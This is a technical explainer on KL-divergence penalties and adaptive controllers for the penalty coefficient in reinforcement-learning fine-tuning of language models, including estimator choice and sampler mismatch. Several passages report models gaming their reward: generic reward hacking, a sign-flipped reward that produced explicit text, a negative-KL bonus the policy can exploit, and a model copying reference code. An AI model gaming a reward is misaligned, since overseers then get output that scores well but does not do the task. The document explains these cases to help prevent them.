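# Stability of nested adaptive controllers that tune regularization during fine-tuning

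## Divergence penalties and the feedback loops that adjust them

In language model fine-tuning, a nested adaptive controller is a pair of feedback rules that regulate how far a model may move from its starting point. The faster rule adjusts the strength of a penalty on that movement, and the slower rule adjusts how much movement the faster one should allow. Two rules that work well separately can still make a training run oscillate when combined. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in industrial plants, but few tests on language models have been published.

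In reinforcement learning, a team samples a pretrained model's responses to a set of prompts, gives each response a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so optimizing hard against it tends to produce responses that read badly despite their high scores. This is called reward hacking.

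The classic remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and to charge the model in training for departing from it. Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy, written π. The objective is then the average reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the penalty coefficient β sets how heavily this drift is penalized. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this penalty on GPT-2 both to limit reward hacking and to keep outputs varied. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the human labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant.

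### What a KL value means

Take a model that can give only two answers, A and B. The reference model picks each half the time; after some training the policy picks A 80% of the time. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's:

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, so averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives 0.223.

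Now let A earn a reward of 1 and B nothing. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, derives the policy that maximizes the objective exactly: multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For the two-answer model this gives:

| β | Probability of A at the optimum | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
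| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 nearly quadruples the drift, but halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 less than doubles it, because drift in this example can't exceed 0.69, the value for a policy that always answers A. So the effect of the same adjustment depends on the current value of β.

Nobody can work out such a table in advance for a real language model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL value and used a feedback rule to find β.

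### Drift and the size of each update

Much of the literature also uses a second KL penalty, often written with the same letter β, that does not involve a reference model. It comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used. PPO makes several passes over each batch of samples. As the weights change, the samples become less representative of the current policy, so PPO limits how far the policy may move before it draws new ones.

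Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried two ways of limiting how far each update moves the policy in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The first, clipping, removes any incentive to push the ratio of new to old probabilities outside a narrow interval, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one from the objective. Both methods compare the new policy with the policy just before the update, so the point of comparison changes during training, whereas a reference model stays fixed.

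A small change per update puts no cap on drift. In the two-answer model, let the probability of A go from 0.50 to 0.57, then to 0.64, 0.71 and 0.78. Each step has a KL of between 0.010 and 0.013. After four steps the drift from the starting point is 0.17, nearly four times the sum of the steps. Typical targets differ accordingly. Schulman and colleagues tried targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 per update on simulated robots, while Ziegler and colleagues, in one experiment, aimed for 8 nats between the policy and the reference model. (The units differ as well: the robot figures are per action, and the 8 nats cover a whole 24-token continuation.)

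The per-update penalty is easy to overlook when it takes the form of clipping. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The two versions produced indistinguishable training curves on five simulated-robot benchmarks. A run that combines clipping with a reference penalty therefore applies two divergence penalties, even if its configuration file lists a single β.

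Penalties that keep the policy near the reference model can conflict with those that keep it near its own latest version. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that the overlap between those two regions shrinks as training proceeds. They combined both penalties in a weighted sum and compared it with ordinary PPO on a helpfulness task. Mean reward rose from 9.07 to 9.52, and a judge model preferred the new version's answers 58.5% of the time. The experiment compared objectives rather than controllers, but the math also matters for controller design because the weighted sum is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the initial and current policies. If a controller measured KL against that blend, its reference would change during training, so a steady reading would no longer imply a steady distance from the starting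 model.

The word "drift" does not by itself identify which quantity a paper means. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses "policy drift" for the gap between the distribution that generates the samples and the one the update assumes, although its remedy includes an ordinary penalty toward a fixed base model. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) applies its adaptive β to KL to the old policy, with a default target of 0.02. Anyone borrowing a target or a gain should check which KL it applies to.

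*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares runs that penalize divergence from the reference model with runs that have only an entropy bonus. With the rest of the pipeline unchanged, KL divergence between consecutive updates escalated only in the runs without the reference penalty.

### How a feedback loop works

A feedback rule measures a result and uses the measurement to adjust the cause. For example, a person in a shower feels water at 30 °C (the measured value), wants 38 °C (the target), and turns the tap to correct the 8-degree difference (the error). The gain is how far the person turns the tap for each degree of error, and the lag is the few seconds the new mixture takes to come up the pipe.

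When the water is still cold after the first turn of the tap, an impatient bather turns it further, and the water that eventually arrives is far too hot. The bather then overcorrects toward cold. This is oscillation, and it is usually caused by high gain together with long lag. Smaller turns, or a pause after each one, let the swings die out, a tendency called damping. If the tap is already fully open, the water gets no hotter however large the error, a condition engineers call saturation.

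In fine-tuning, the controller measures KL and adjusts β. Raising β reduces drift. Limits on β produce saturation. *Beyond Importance Sampling*, for example, keeps β between 0.01 and 5. The policy responds to a new β gradually, rather than all at once after a delay. The policy lag τ is the number of updates the policy needs to complete about 63% of that response.

### Three processes at once

With both feedback rules switched on, three things change during a run.

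| Process | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning | Sampled responses, their rewards, the current β | The model's weights |
| Inner loop (faster rule) | Measured KL, the current target | β |
| Outer loop (slower rule) | Reward, entropy or evaluation scores | The target |

Entropy is a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are.

Suppose rewards have been rising and the outer loop raises the KL target from 0.2 to 0.3. Measured KL is still 0.2, which is now below target, so the inner loop starts to reduce β. Under the weaker penalty, the policy moves further from the reference model, taking roughly τ updates to respond to each change in β. This changes its rewards, which the outer loop uses for its next adjustment. If that adjustment comes too early, the rewards won't yet reflect the previous change, and the outer loop can overcorrect. The outer loop has a longer delay than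 the inner loop because its changes take effect through the inner loop.

Most published controllers have only the inner loop. The clearest published example of an outer rule is *SAFE* (Maity, 2026), which raises the tolerated KL when smoothed reward improves faster than a set rate and lowers it when improvement falls short, within limits of 0.1 and 0.6. But SAFE doesn't test the full nested arrangement, because it has no inner rule that searches for the right β. Instead, its penalty is zero below the tolerance and grows with the square of the excess above it, with more weight when entropy is low. The tolerance and penalty also update on the same optimization passes, so the outer rule is slower only because it smooths the reward signal more heavily.

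### What stability looks like in a training log

A controlled run has converged when both β and the KL target have levelled off and measured KL stays in a narrow band around the target. The KL curve is never perfectly flat because each measurement uses a limited sample. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* describes well-tuned penalized runs in which KL grows early and then rises slowly. Such a curve is healthy but doesn't meet this definition of convergence.

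In a damped oscillation, KL overshoots the target, falls below it and comes back, with each swing smaller than the last. With a target of 0.2, successive peaks might be 0.32, 0.25 and 0.22. β also oscillates, but it lags behind KL. If the rule raises β as long as KL is above the target, β peaks as KL drops back through the target. This lag is a useful sign that the controller is involved in the swings.

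A sustained oscillation has peaks of constant height. It is easy to miss in a summary because KL averaged over the whole run can be almost exactly on target even if KL never stays there for long.

Divergence is an unlucky word, given that KL divergence is something every run has. Applied to a run, it means that the swings grow, or that KL climbs away from the target and does not come back. β often ends up stuck at its limit. Maity prints a log of a collapse from a run without the adaptive tolerance. Over 150 steps the KL estimate went from −0.09 to 0.12, then 1.36, then 2.89, while reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. (True KL cannot be negative. The first reading is an artefact of estimating it from samples.)

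Interference, in which one rule's corrections act as disturbances to the other, is harder to spot because it does not show in any single curve. β and the target both keep changing while reward does not improve, and either one would settle if the other were held fixed. A rule like SAFE's could in principle cause something similar. It tightens the tolerance when reward stalls, but a tighter tolerance can itself hold reward back, and the rule would then keep tightening the tolerance until it reached its floor. This is a deduction from the rule; Maity does not report it happening.

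All of these terms describe the controller, which can behave well even when the model is poor. Maity points out that a policy can stay within acceptable KL limits while its outputs become steadily more deterministic. Conversely, Lambert shows the log of a run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 with β set to zero, where reward climbs while KL rises and then wanders, and describes the shape as healthy.

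### Where the idea came from

KL control began outside language modelling, as a branch of optimal control in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to fine-tuning in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on data, froze a copy as the prior, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the melodies the network generated and, in a separate test, its strings encoding drug-like molecules. One of the older methods they adapted used the previous iteration's policy as its prior, so the confusion between drift and per-update change is older than PPO.

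*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) then applied the same penalty to conversational models. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), models trained without the penalty quickly diverged from the pretrained prior and continued to diverge.

The use of feedback to adjust the penalty coefficient β came from PPO. Schulman and colleagues noted that a single β is hard to choose even within one problem, because conditions change as learning proceeds. Their adaptive rule doubles β when the per-update KL exceeds 1.5 times the target and halves it when KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. The rule's best average score on their robot benchmark was 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined feedback with the frozen reference from Jaques and colleagues, adjusting β with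 a proportional controller, whose correction grows with the error.

Adaptive KL controllers have since fallen out of favour. According to Lambert, current practice favours a small constant β, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. Recent recipes for tool-using agents instead guard against a gap between the policy being trained and the policy that generated the samples.

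## Deciding whether to adapt the penalty and whether to add a second loop

A team that wants to manage drift can leave β at zero, fix it at a constant, change it on a preset schedule, let a controller adjust it to keep drift near a fixed target, or add a second rule that adjusts the target too.

| Choice | Set before the run | Left to the run |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing | Drift |
| Fixed β | One number | Drift |
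| Preset schedule | β at every step | Drift |
| One controller | Target, gain, limits on β | β |
| Nested controllers | Gains and limits for both rules, and the signal for the slower one | β and the target |

Only the last two rows use measurements from the run, so only they can add the controller oscillations described in the previous section.

### The case for a controller

Ziegler and colleagues originally adapted β to make their runs comparable. One thing they wanted to know was whether 5,000 human labels taught a style as well as 20,000. In their sentiment experiments, a policy that moved further from the initial model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. If the 20,000-label run had ended at a KL of 12 nats and the 5,000-label run at 7, a labeler comparing their outputs would have been judging the difference in drift as well as the difference in labels. Because the random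 seed alone could change the final KL considerably, the team adjusted β during training to hold KL at 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptive writing.

The paper doesn't explain why runs with the same β drift by different amounts, but incomplete training is probably part of the reason. In theory each β has one optimal policy, but a run that stops before reaching it can stop in many places. After the two million sampled continuations of a standard run, the policies still earned clearly less reward than the best possible policy at the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap.

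A KL target also transfers better between reward models than a fixed penalty coefficient β does. The optimal policy depends on reward divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value that suits one reward model may be far too weak for another. This advantage matters less now that many runs use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels their overall scale.

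Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller but did not use it for summarization, where they fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts.

Run length also matters, because their controller can change β by at most 2% per update. A style run had about 1,950 updates, which is ample time to recover from a poor starting value. Over 40 updates, the length of one run discussed below, the same controller could do little more than double β, so the initial guess matters nearly as much as it does with a fixed coefficient.

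A preset schedule suits changes that the team can foresee, such as a strong penalty for the first hundred steps and a weaker one afterwards. It doesn't use the run's measurements, so noise in them can't disturb it. For the same reason, it can't correct for an unlucky seed, even if the team copied the schedule from the log of a well-controlled run.

### Why many current recipes use little penalty or none

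Training software has moved away from adaptive KL control. Lambert notes that the training library TRL deleted its adaptive KL controller in a rewrite, and that open-instruct, the code used for the OLMo-2 run mentioned earlier, applies a constant β of 0.05. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use no reference policy.

There are decent reasons for this. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, so the policy has less to gain from producing strange text. Dropping the reference model also saves a forward pass on every sampled response. And reinforcement learning seems to limit drift even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which training on the model's own samples favoured, among the policies that solved a new task, those closest to the starting model. In the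 same work, drift predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model lost, with an R² of 0.96. They measured drift as KL in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs. So drift is worth logging even when nothing controls it.

Two teams tried a small penalty on long, multi-step tasks and decided against it. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to write programs for graphics processors and revise them over several turns. With longer training, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. An early sign appeared at about step 48, when a growing share of responses began opening with phrases like "Okay Amigos" instead of the usual "Okay,". The nonsense followed 15 steps later. Penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning without making it more stable, and in the plotted comparison of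 0.001 against 0, reward levelled off with the penalty on. Changing how the loss accounts for response length, together with tightly limiting the size of each gradient, held off the nonsense until step 100.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The first version of the paper reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered reward overall. They don't give the penalty's coefficient, β, or the size of either effect. Their final recipe sets β to zero.

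The two results are consistent on the drawback of a penalty but not on its benefit. Both experiments held β constant, so neither result is evidence against controllers. A controller with a generous target would reduce β while drift was still small and might avoid much of the early slowdown, but neither paper tests this. The penalty also reduces reward somewhat by design, because it keeps the model close to the reference model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far the reward can be trusted.

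### Drift from the sampling policy

Teams that train agents now worry more about a different gap, the one between the two copies of the model they usually run. An inference engine uses one copy to generate responses, and a separate trainer uses the other to compute updates. The copies should give every token the same probability, but their probabilities can differ because they run on different software, often at limited numerical precision, and the generating copy may be a few updates old. Ivison and colleagues allow it to lag by up to four steps.

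The update rule corrects for the gap by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. For rare tokens, a small difference in probability can change this ratio a lot. If one copy gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the other 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Long tasks contain many such tokens, and an unlikely token early on changes everything that follows. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 model turns but none in pilot runs with fewer than five. In a post about this mismatch, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show four failed GRPO runs that trained a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools.

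A penalty toward the reference model doesn't measure this gap, because both copies can be 0.2 nats from the reference and still disagree with each other. The newer remedies therefore act on the disagreement directly. Ivison and colleagues compute the model's final layer at higher precision and use an algorithm called DPPO, which leaves a token out of the update when the two copies' probabilities for it differ too much. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi use similar masks.

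Tool use creates a further difficulty for any controller that relies on averages. Microsoft (2026) describes an instability that begins when tool outputs lead the model into situations the reference policy rarely encounters. Overall KL, entropy and reward can look normal while the instability builds up, so neither an inner loop based on average KL nor an outer loop based on entropy or reward would react.

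### What a KL target can do about a faulty reward

A controller can hold KL on target while the policy learns the wrong thing. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that keeping a policy near a reference suppresses useful improvement and obscures the question of which objective to optimize.

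Ziegler and colleagues report an example in which a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. The sign of the KL term was flipped too, so the penalty still pulled the policy toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to respond to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. A KL controller would not have flagged it. Their summarization models had a subtler fault. The model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles, and the researchers suspected that some labelers had mainly checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

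The reply is that a limit on drift also limits the damage. Let $h$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response. Wang and colleagues use a standard inequality, which holds for any positive constant $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{c h}\right]\right)$$

The last term depends only on the reference model, so it stays the same throughout the run. The upper bound on the average error increases as drift grows.

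Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of the reference model's answers by 4 points and scores the rest correctly. The average error starts at 0.04. A policy within 0.2 nats of the reference can give overrated answers at most about 12% of the time, which caps the average error at 0.49. At 4.6 nats, it can give only overrated answers. To give only answers with a particular flaw, a policy must drift $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the reference, where $p$ is the share of reference answers with that flaw. The 8-nat target from 2019 therefore lets a policy fully exploit a flaw that occurs in one reference answer in 3,000. Limiting drift does protect against reward model errors, but only weakly at the targets people use for long responses.

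The penalty protects against gibberish. Without it, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment model continued a sentence with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The direct remedy for a faulty reward is to fix it. Baronio and colleagues found that their model was copying the reference code instead of writing its own, and gave such answers zero reward. Rewards can be faulty even when a program checks the answers. Ivison and colleagues used another model to review the automatic checks on their 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76.4% of them as too weak to enforce a correct solution, and the team had most of those rewritten.

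Wang and colleagues use drift in a third way. They leave KL uncontrolled but assume that reward errors grow with it, and they adjust the rewards to hedge against those errors. On a model with half a billion parameters, their method raised the score given by a separate, stronger reward model by 1.43 at its best point, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. Part of the gain came from letting the assumed error grow with drift. The method is a feedback rule without a target, so an outer loop would have nothing to set.

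### When a second loop has a job

An outer loop is useful if the right target is unknown or changes during the run, and if some slower signal carries information about it.

The right target is usually unknown. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the training reward kept rising with drift, while the score from the separate reward model peaked and then fell. Starting from the same model, the score peaked at 27 nats with PPO, 39 with GRPO and 45 with another method. A target copied from the PPO run would have stopped GRPO about 12 nats before its peak.

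But not knowing the best target doesn't by itself justify a second loop. If the best target doesn't change during training, a team can try three or four values in separate runs and keep the best, with no risk that two rules will interfere. The argument for a loop is stronger when each run is too expensive to repeat, and strongest when the target moves. Ziegler and colleagues had such a case in their summarization runs, where they retrained the reward model 19 times using fresh labels on the current policy's outputs. After each retraining, the reward model had seen text further from the reference, so a looser limit on drift would have been easier to defend. They also had a suitable slow signal, because labelers kept comparing the current policy's summaries with the original model's. They used those comparisons to track progress and train the reward model, but left β fixed.

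The training reward is a poor signal for adjusting the target when it comes from a reward model. At GRPO's peak in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the training reward had improved by 2.80 and the separate score by only 1.27. A rule that loosens the target whenever training reward rises would carry the policy past the peak. SAFE, the nested design mentioned earlier, uses the training reward, so it is vulnerable to this problem. The training reward is a better guide when it comes from a sound programmatic check, but teams tend to drop the penalty altogether in those runs. Nested control therefore has a fairly narrow use, in runs with a learned reward and an independent evaluation that arrives during training.

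The evaluation must also be precise enough to act on. Ivison and colleagues tested their model on a held-out benchmark every 100 steps of a 500-step run and kept the checkpoint with the highest score. An outer loop would get five readings from that run. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 49.4 to 65.6, with a standard error of about 2 points on each score. If the gain came evenly, the score rose roughly 3 points between readings, but the difference between two readings has a standard error of nearly 3 points. A rule that moved the target after each evaluation would therefore mostly be responding to noise.

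## Measuring drift accurately enough to control it

Training code cannot compute drift exactly, because the exact value is a sum over every response the model could give. It instead estimates drift from the responses in each batch, and the controller acts on that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the controller holds the estimate at the target while the actual drift is at some other value.

### Three ways to estimate KL

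For a sampled response $y$, let $s = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. This log ratio is positive when the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference does. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of turning it into an estimate:

$$k_1 = s \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 \qquad k_3 = e^{-s} - 1 + s$$

The average of k1 over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence by definition, so k1 is unbiased, but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but it is biased, so some error remains no matter how many samples are averaged. k3 adds to k1 a term that averages zero and tends to be large when $s$ is negative, which makes k3 both unbiased and never negative.

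Take again the two-answer model, with the policy at 80% A and a true KL of 0.193.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the sample is A | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Value if the sample is B | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's answers | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Standard deviation of one sample | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

With k1, a batch of ten answers gives a negative average whenever six or fewer of them are A, which happens 12% of the time. k2 varies the least of the three here, but its average is 11% too low. This is because k2's average is half the variance of $s$ plus half the square of the KL (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026), and that sum is close to the KL only when drift is small.

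Schulman measured the same properties on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. To bring the standard error down to 10% of the KL, k1 would therefore need 40,000 samples and k3 about 200. At a true KL of 0.5, k1 would need 400 samples and k3 about 290, so most of k3's advantage disappears as drift grows. Between the same two KL values, the bias of k2 rose from 0.2% of the true KL to 25%.

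On language models, k3 can be much noisier than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varied so much because of occasional negative reviews, for which $e^{-s}$ is very large because the original model gave them a far higher probability than the fine-tuned one did.

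Much of this goes away if the code applies k3 to each token and adds up the results, as training libraries generally do. Suppose the log-probability of a 20-token response is 10 nats higher under the reference than under the policy. k3 is about 22,000 when applied to the whole response, but the token-level values sum to about 3 if the 10 nats are spread evenly over the tokens.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, using a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellization. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the log ratio of the sampled token. The estimate still varies with which responses are sampled, but this removes the noise from relying on a single token at each position. It is unbiased, never negative, and never noisier than k1. In the film-review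 test its standard deviation was 0.11, roughly what k1 would achieve with twice the batch size.

They also used the method to estimate the gradient of the KL penalty during training. Over five repeated runs, reward and KL varied widely with the ordinary estimator and much less with the new one. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at β between 0.01 and 0.1. The new estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL.

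Using the full distributions mostly adds data transfer. It doesn't change the order of the running time, because both models already compute them. But Amos (2026) notes in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that k1, k2 and k3 need only two numbers per token from each model, which matters when the policy and the reference run on separate machines.

### KL per token and KL per response

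The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). Training code may log that sum or the average per token, and changes in response length affect the two differently.

Suppose the policy's KL from the reference stays at 0.02 nats per token while its responses grow from 200 tokens to 400. KL per response then doubles from 4 nats to 8. A controller with a target of 4 nats per response would raise β, although the policy is no further from the reference per token than before.

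Conversely, KL per token can fall while KL per response stays the same. Suppose all the drift in a 200-token response comes from ten tokens of 0.4 nats each. If the policy adds 200 tokens of boilerplate that the reference would also have written, KL per response stays at 4 nats, but KL per token halves from 0.02 to 0.01 nats. A controller with a per-token target would then lower β.

Neither per-response nor per-token drift is the right unit in general. A per-response target suits short outputs of stable length, but it effectively penalizes length in reasoning models, whose responses often get much longer during training. "Per token" is also ambiguous, because the average can be taken over all tokens at once, or within each response and then across responses. If one response has 100 tokens averaging 0.05 nats and another has 900 averaging 0.01, the first method gives 0.014 nats per token and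 the second gives 0.03.

This also limits the use of published ranges. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for an older trainer in its TRL library, recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10. Its example settings allow 32 new tokens, so the upper end is about 0.3 nats per token. Over a 4,000-token response, the same 10 nats would be 0.0025 per token.

### What a negative reading does to the controller

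If the target is 0.2 and a k1 average is −0.1, the controller lowers β, as it would for any reading below target. How much harm this does depends on why the average is negative.

A negative KL reading may be sampling noise. If so, the next reading is as likely to be too high as too low, and a controller that makes small corrections will mostly reverse the error. With the 2% cap that Ziegler and colleagues used, it takes 35 negative readings in a row to halve β, whereas PPO's doubling-and-halving rule would halve it after one.

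The more serious cause is a mismatch between the distribution that generates the responses and the one used to score them. All three estimators assume the two are the same, but many generation settings make them differ. The resulting error has a consistent direction, so larger batches don't reduce it.

Top-k sampling is the standard example. The sampler draws only from the k most likely tokens, but the code scores each one with its probability under the full distribution. Suppose the reference gives those k tokens a combined probability of 0.9, and the policy has flattened out and gives them 0.5. If the proportions within the top k and within the remaining tokens haven't changed, every sampled token has a log ratio of $\ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$. The k1 estimate is therefore negative, even though the policy has drifted a long way and the true KL at that position is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)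 = 0.51$.

When the training reward is the task reward minus β times the estimated KL, a negative estimate increases the reward. At an estimate of −0.59 per token and a β of 0.1, a 30-token response earns an extra 1.8. Hugging Face warns in its FAQ that earning this bonus may be easier for the model than learning the task. Lowering β shrinks the bonus but also weakens any restraint the penalty still provides.

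A minimum response length opens a similar loophole, because the sampler then ignores the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the reference gives that token a probability of 1% and the policy learns to give it 90%, every other token has a log ratio of −2.3, and the policy pays nothing for its strange preference because the sampler never acts on it. (The FAQ describes the policy as lowering the end token's probability, but that would make the log ratio slightly positive.)

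Switching to k3 hides the fault. In the top-k example, k3 gives a positive, plausible estimate of 0.21, which is less than half the true value. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, when the tokens come from any source other than the distribution the estimator assumes, the result stays nonnegative but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

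The trainer can fix this by renormalizing, which means dividing each token's probability by the total probability of the tokens the sampler could have drawn. In the example, k1 then equals $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$, the correct drift for the truncated policy.

Mismatches of this kind are still fairly common. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler used a mismatched one without correction. They also show that the policy can flatten even without a KL bonus. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model under truncated sampling with no KL term, and counted over-long responses as failures. Its entropy rose sharply within 17 steps, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero by step 50. With renormalization,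 accuracy reached 69.2% at step 100.

Reports from individual users show what such failures can look like, but they are anecdotal, lack controls and often include no diagnosis. In an undated forum post, *Unstable PPO training*, a user training a small Gemma model describes a KL of −5,529.82. The ratio of new to old probabilities averaged more than $10^{15}$, and the run ended in invalid numbers. Sampling noise can't produce values like these. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The user had also tried setting a minimum output length, one of the settings the FAQ warns about.

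In a GitHub issue with comments from May 2021, reposted by Lightrun, a user made the milder complaint that PPO's logged KL could go negative, and asked for it to be replaced with one of Schulman's estimators. The logged value is the per-update KL rather than drift, but the arithmetic is the same.

Wang, Steeves and Liu cite the most informative case, a change to TRL that its maintainers merged on October 16, 2026. In 300-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy ended at 3.63 with truncated sampling, 0.69 without truncation and 0.54 with truncation plus renormalization. With only one run per setting, the small gap between the last two means little.

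### When the estimator is also the penalty

The formula that estimates drift for the controller is often also used as the penalty. When it is, an estimator that gives the right value can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

PPO-style code subtracts β times the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed score. GRPO-style code adds the same term to the loss and differentiates it. Changing the policy alters both the log ratio of each response and how often each response is sampled, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

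The two-answer model shows the consequence. With the policy at 80% A, these are the average gradients with respect to the probability of A:

| Term in the loss | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL | 1.39 |
| k1 | 0 |
| k2 | 1.39 |
| k3 | 1.88 |

Tang and Munos prove in general that differentiating k1 gives a gradient that is zero on average, so it adds noise without restraining drift. Differentiating k2, the biased estimator, gives exactly the right gradient, while differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the KL with the two distributions swapped. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the confusion to choosing a loss by standards meant for estimating the KL's value.

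With k1 in the loss, raising β does not reduce drift. When drift rises above target, the controller therefore keeps raising β until it reaches its limit, adding more noise to every update. Using k3 in the loss causes a less serious problem. If A earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the policy settles at 81% A instead of 88%, with a drift of 0.21 nats instead of 0.33. A controller would compensate by lowering β. With more than two possible answers, though, the policy could have the right amount of drift and still spread it over the answers differently from the intended optimum. The best estimator for the gradient may not be the best one for measuring drift, so a run can use one estimator to update the policy and another for the controller.

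In practice, the difference between the correct KL gradient and the k3 version matters more the further the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems with a β of 0.001, and the two gradients gave similar reward at any given KL. Drift stayed low throughout, and at low drift the two directions of KL are nearly equal. They then trained the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced KL in this experiment, while k3 made little progress.

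The broadest comparison comes from Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with k1 or k3 in either position and a fixed β of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, with the correct gradient | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable, with the swapped gradient |

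Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6.2% on math and 19.1% on college science questions for Qwen, and 15.9% on math and 3.7% on science for Llama. The advantage seems real, but which subject shows the larger advantage depends on the model. The team measured forward KL and entropy during training, and neither explained the advantage.

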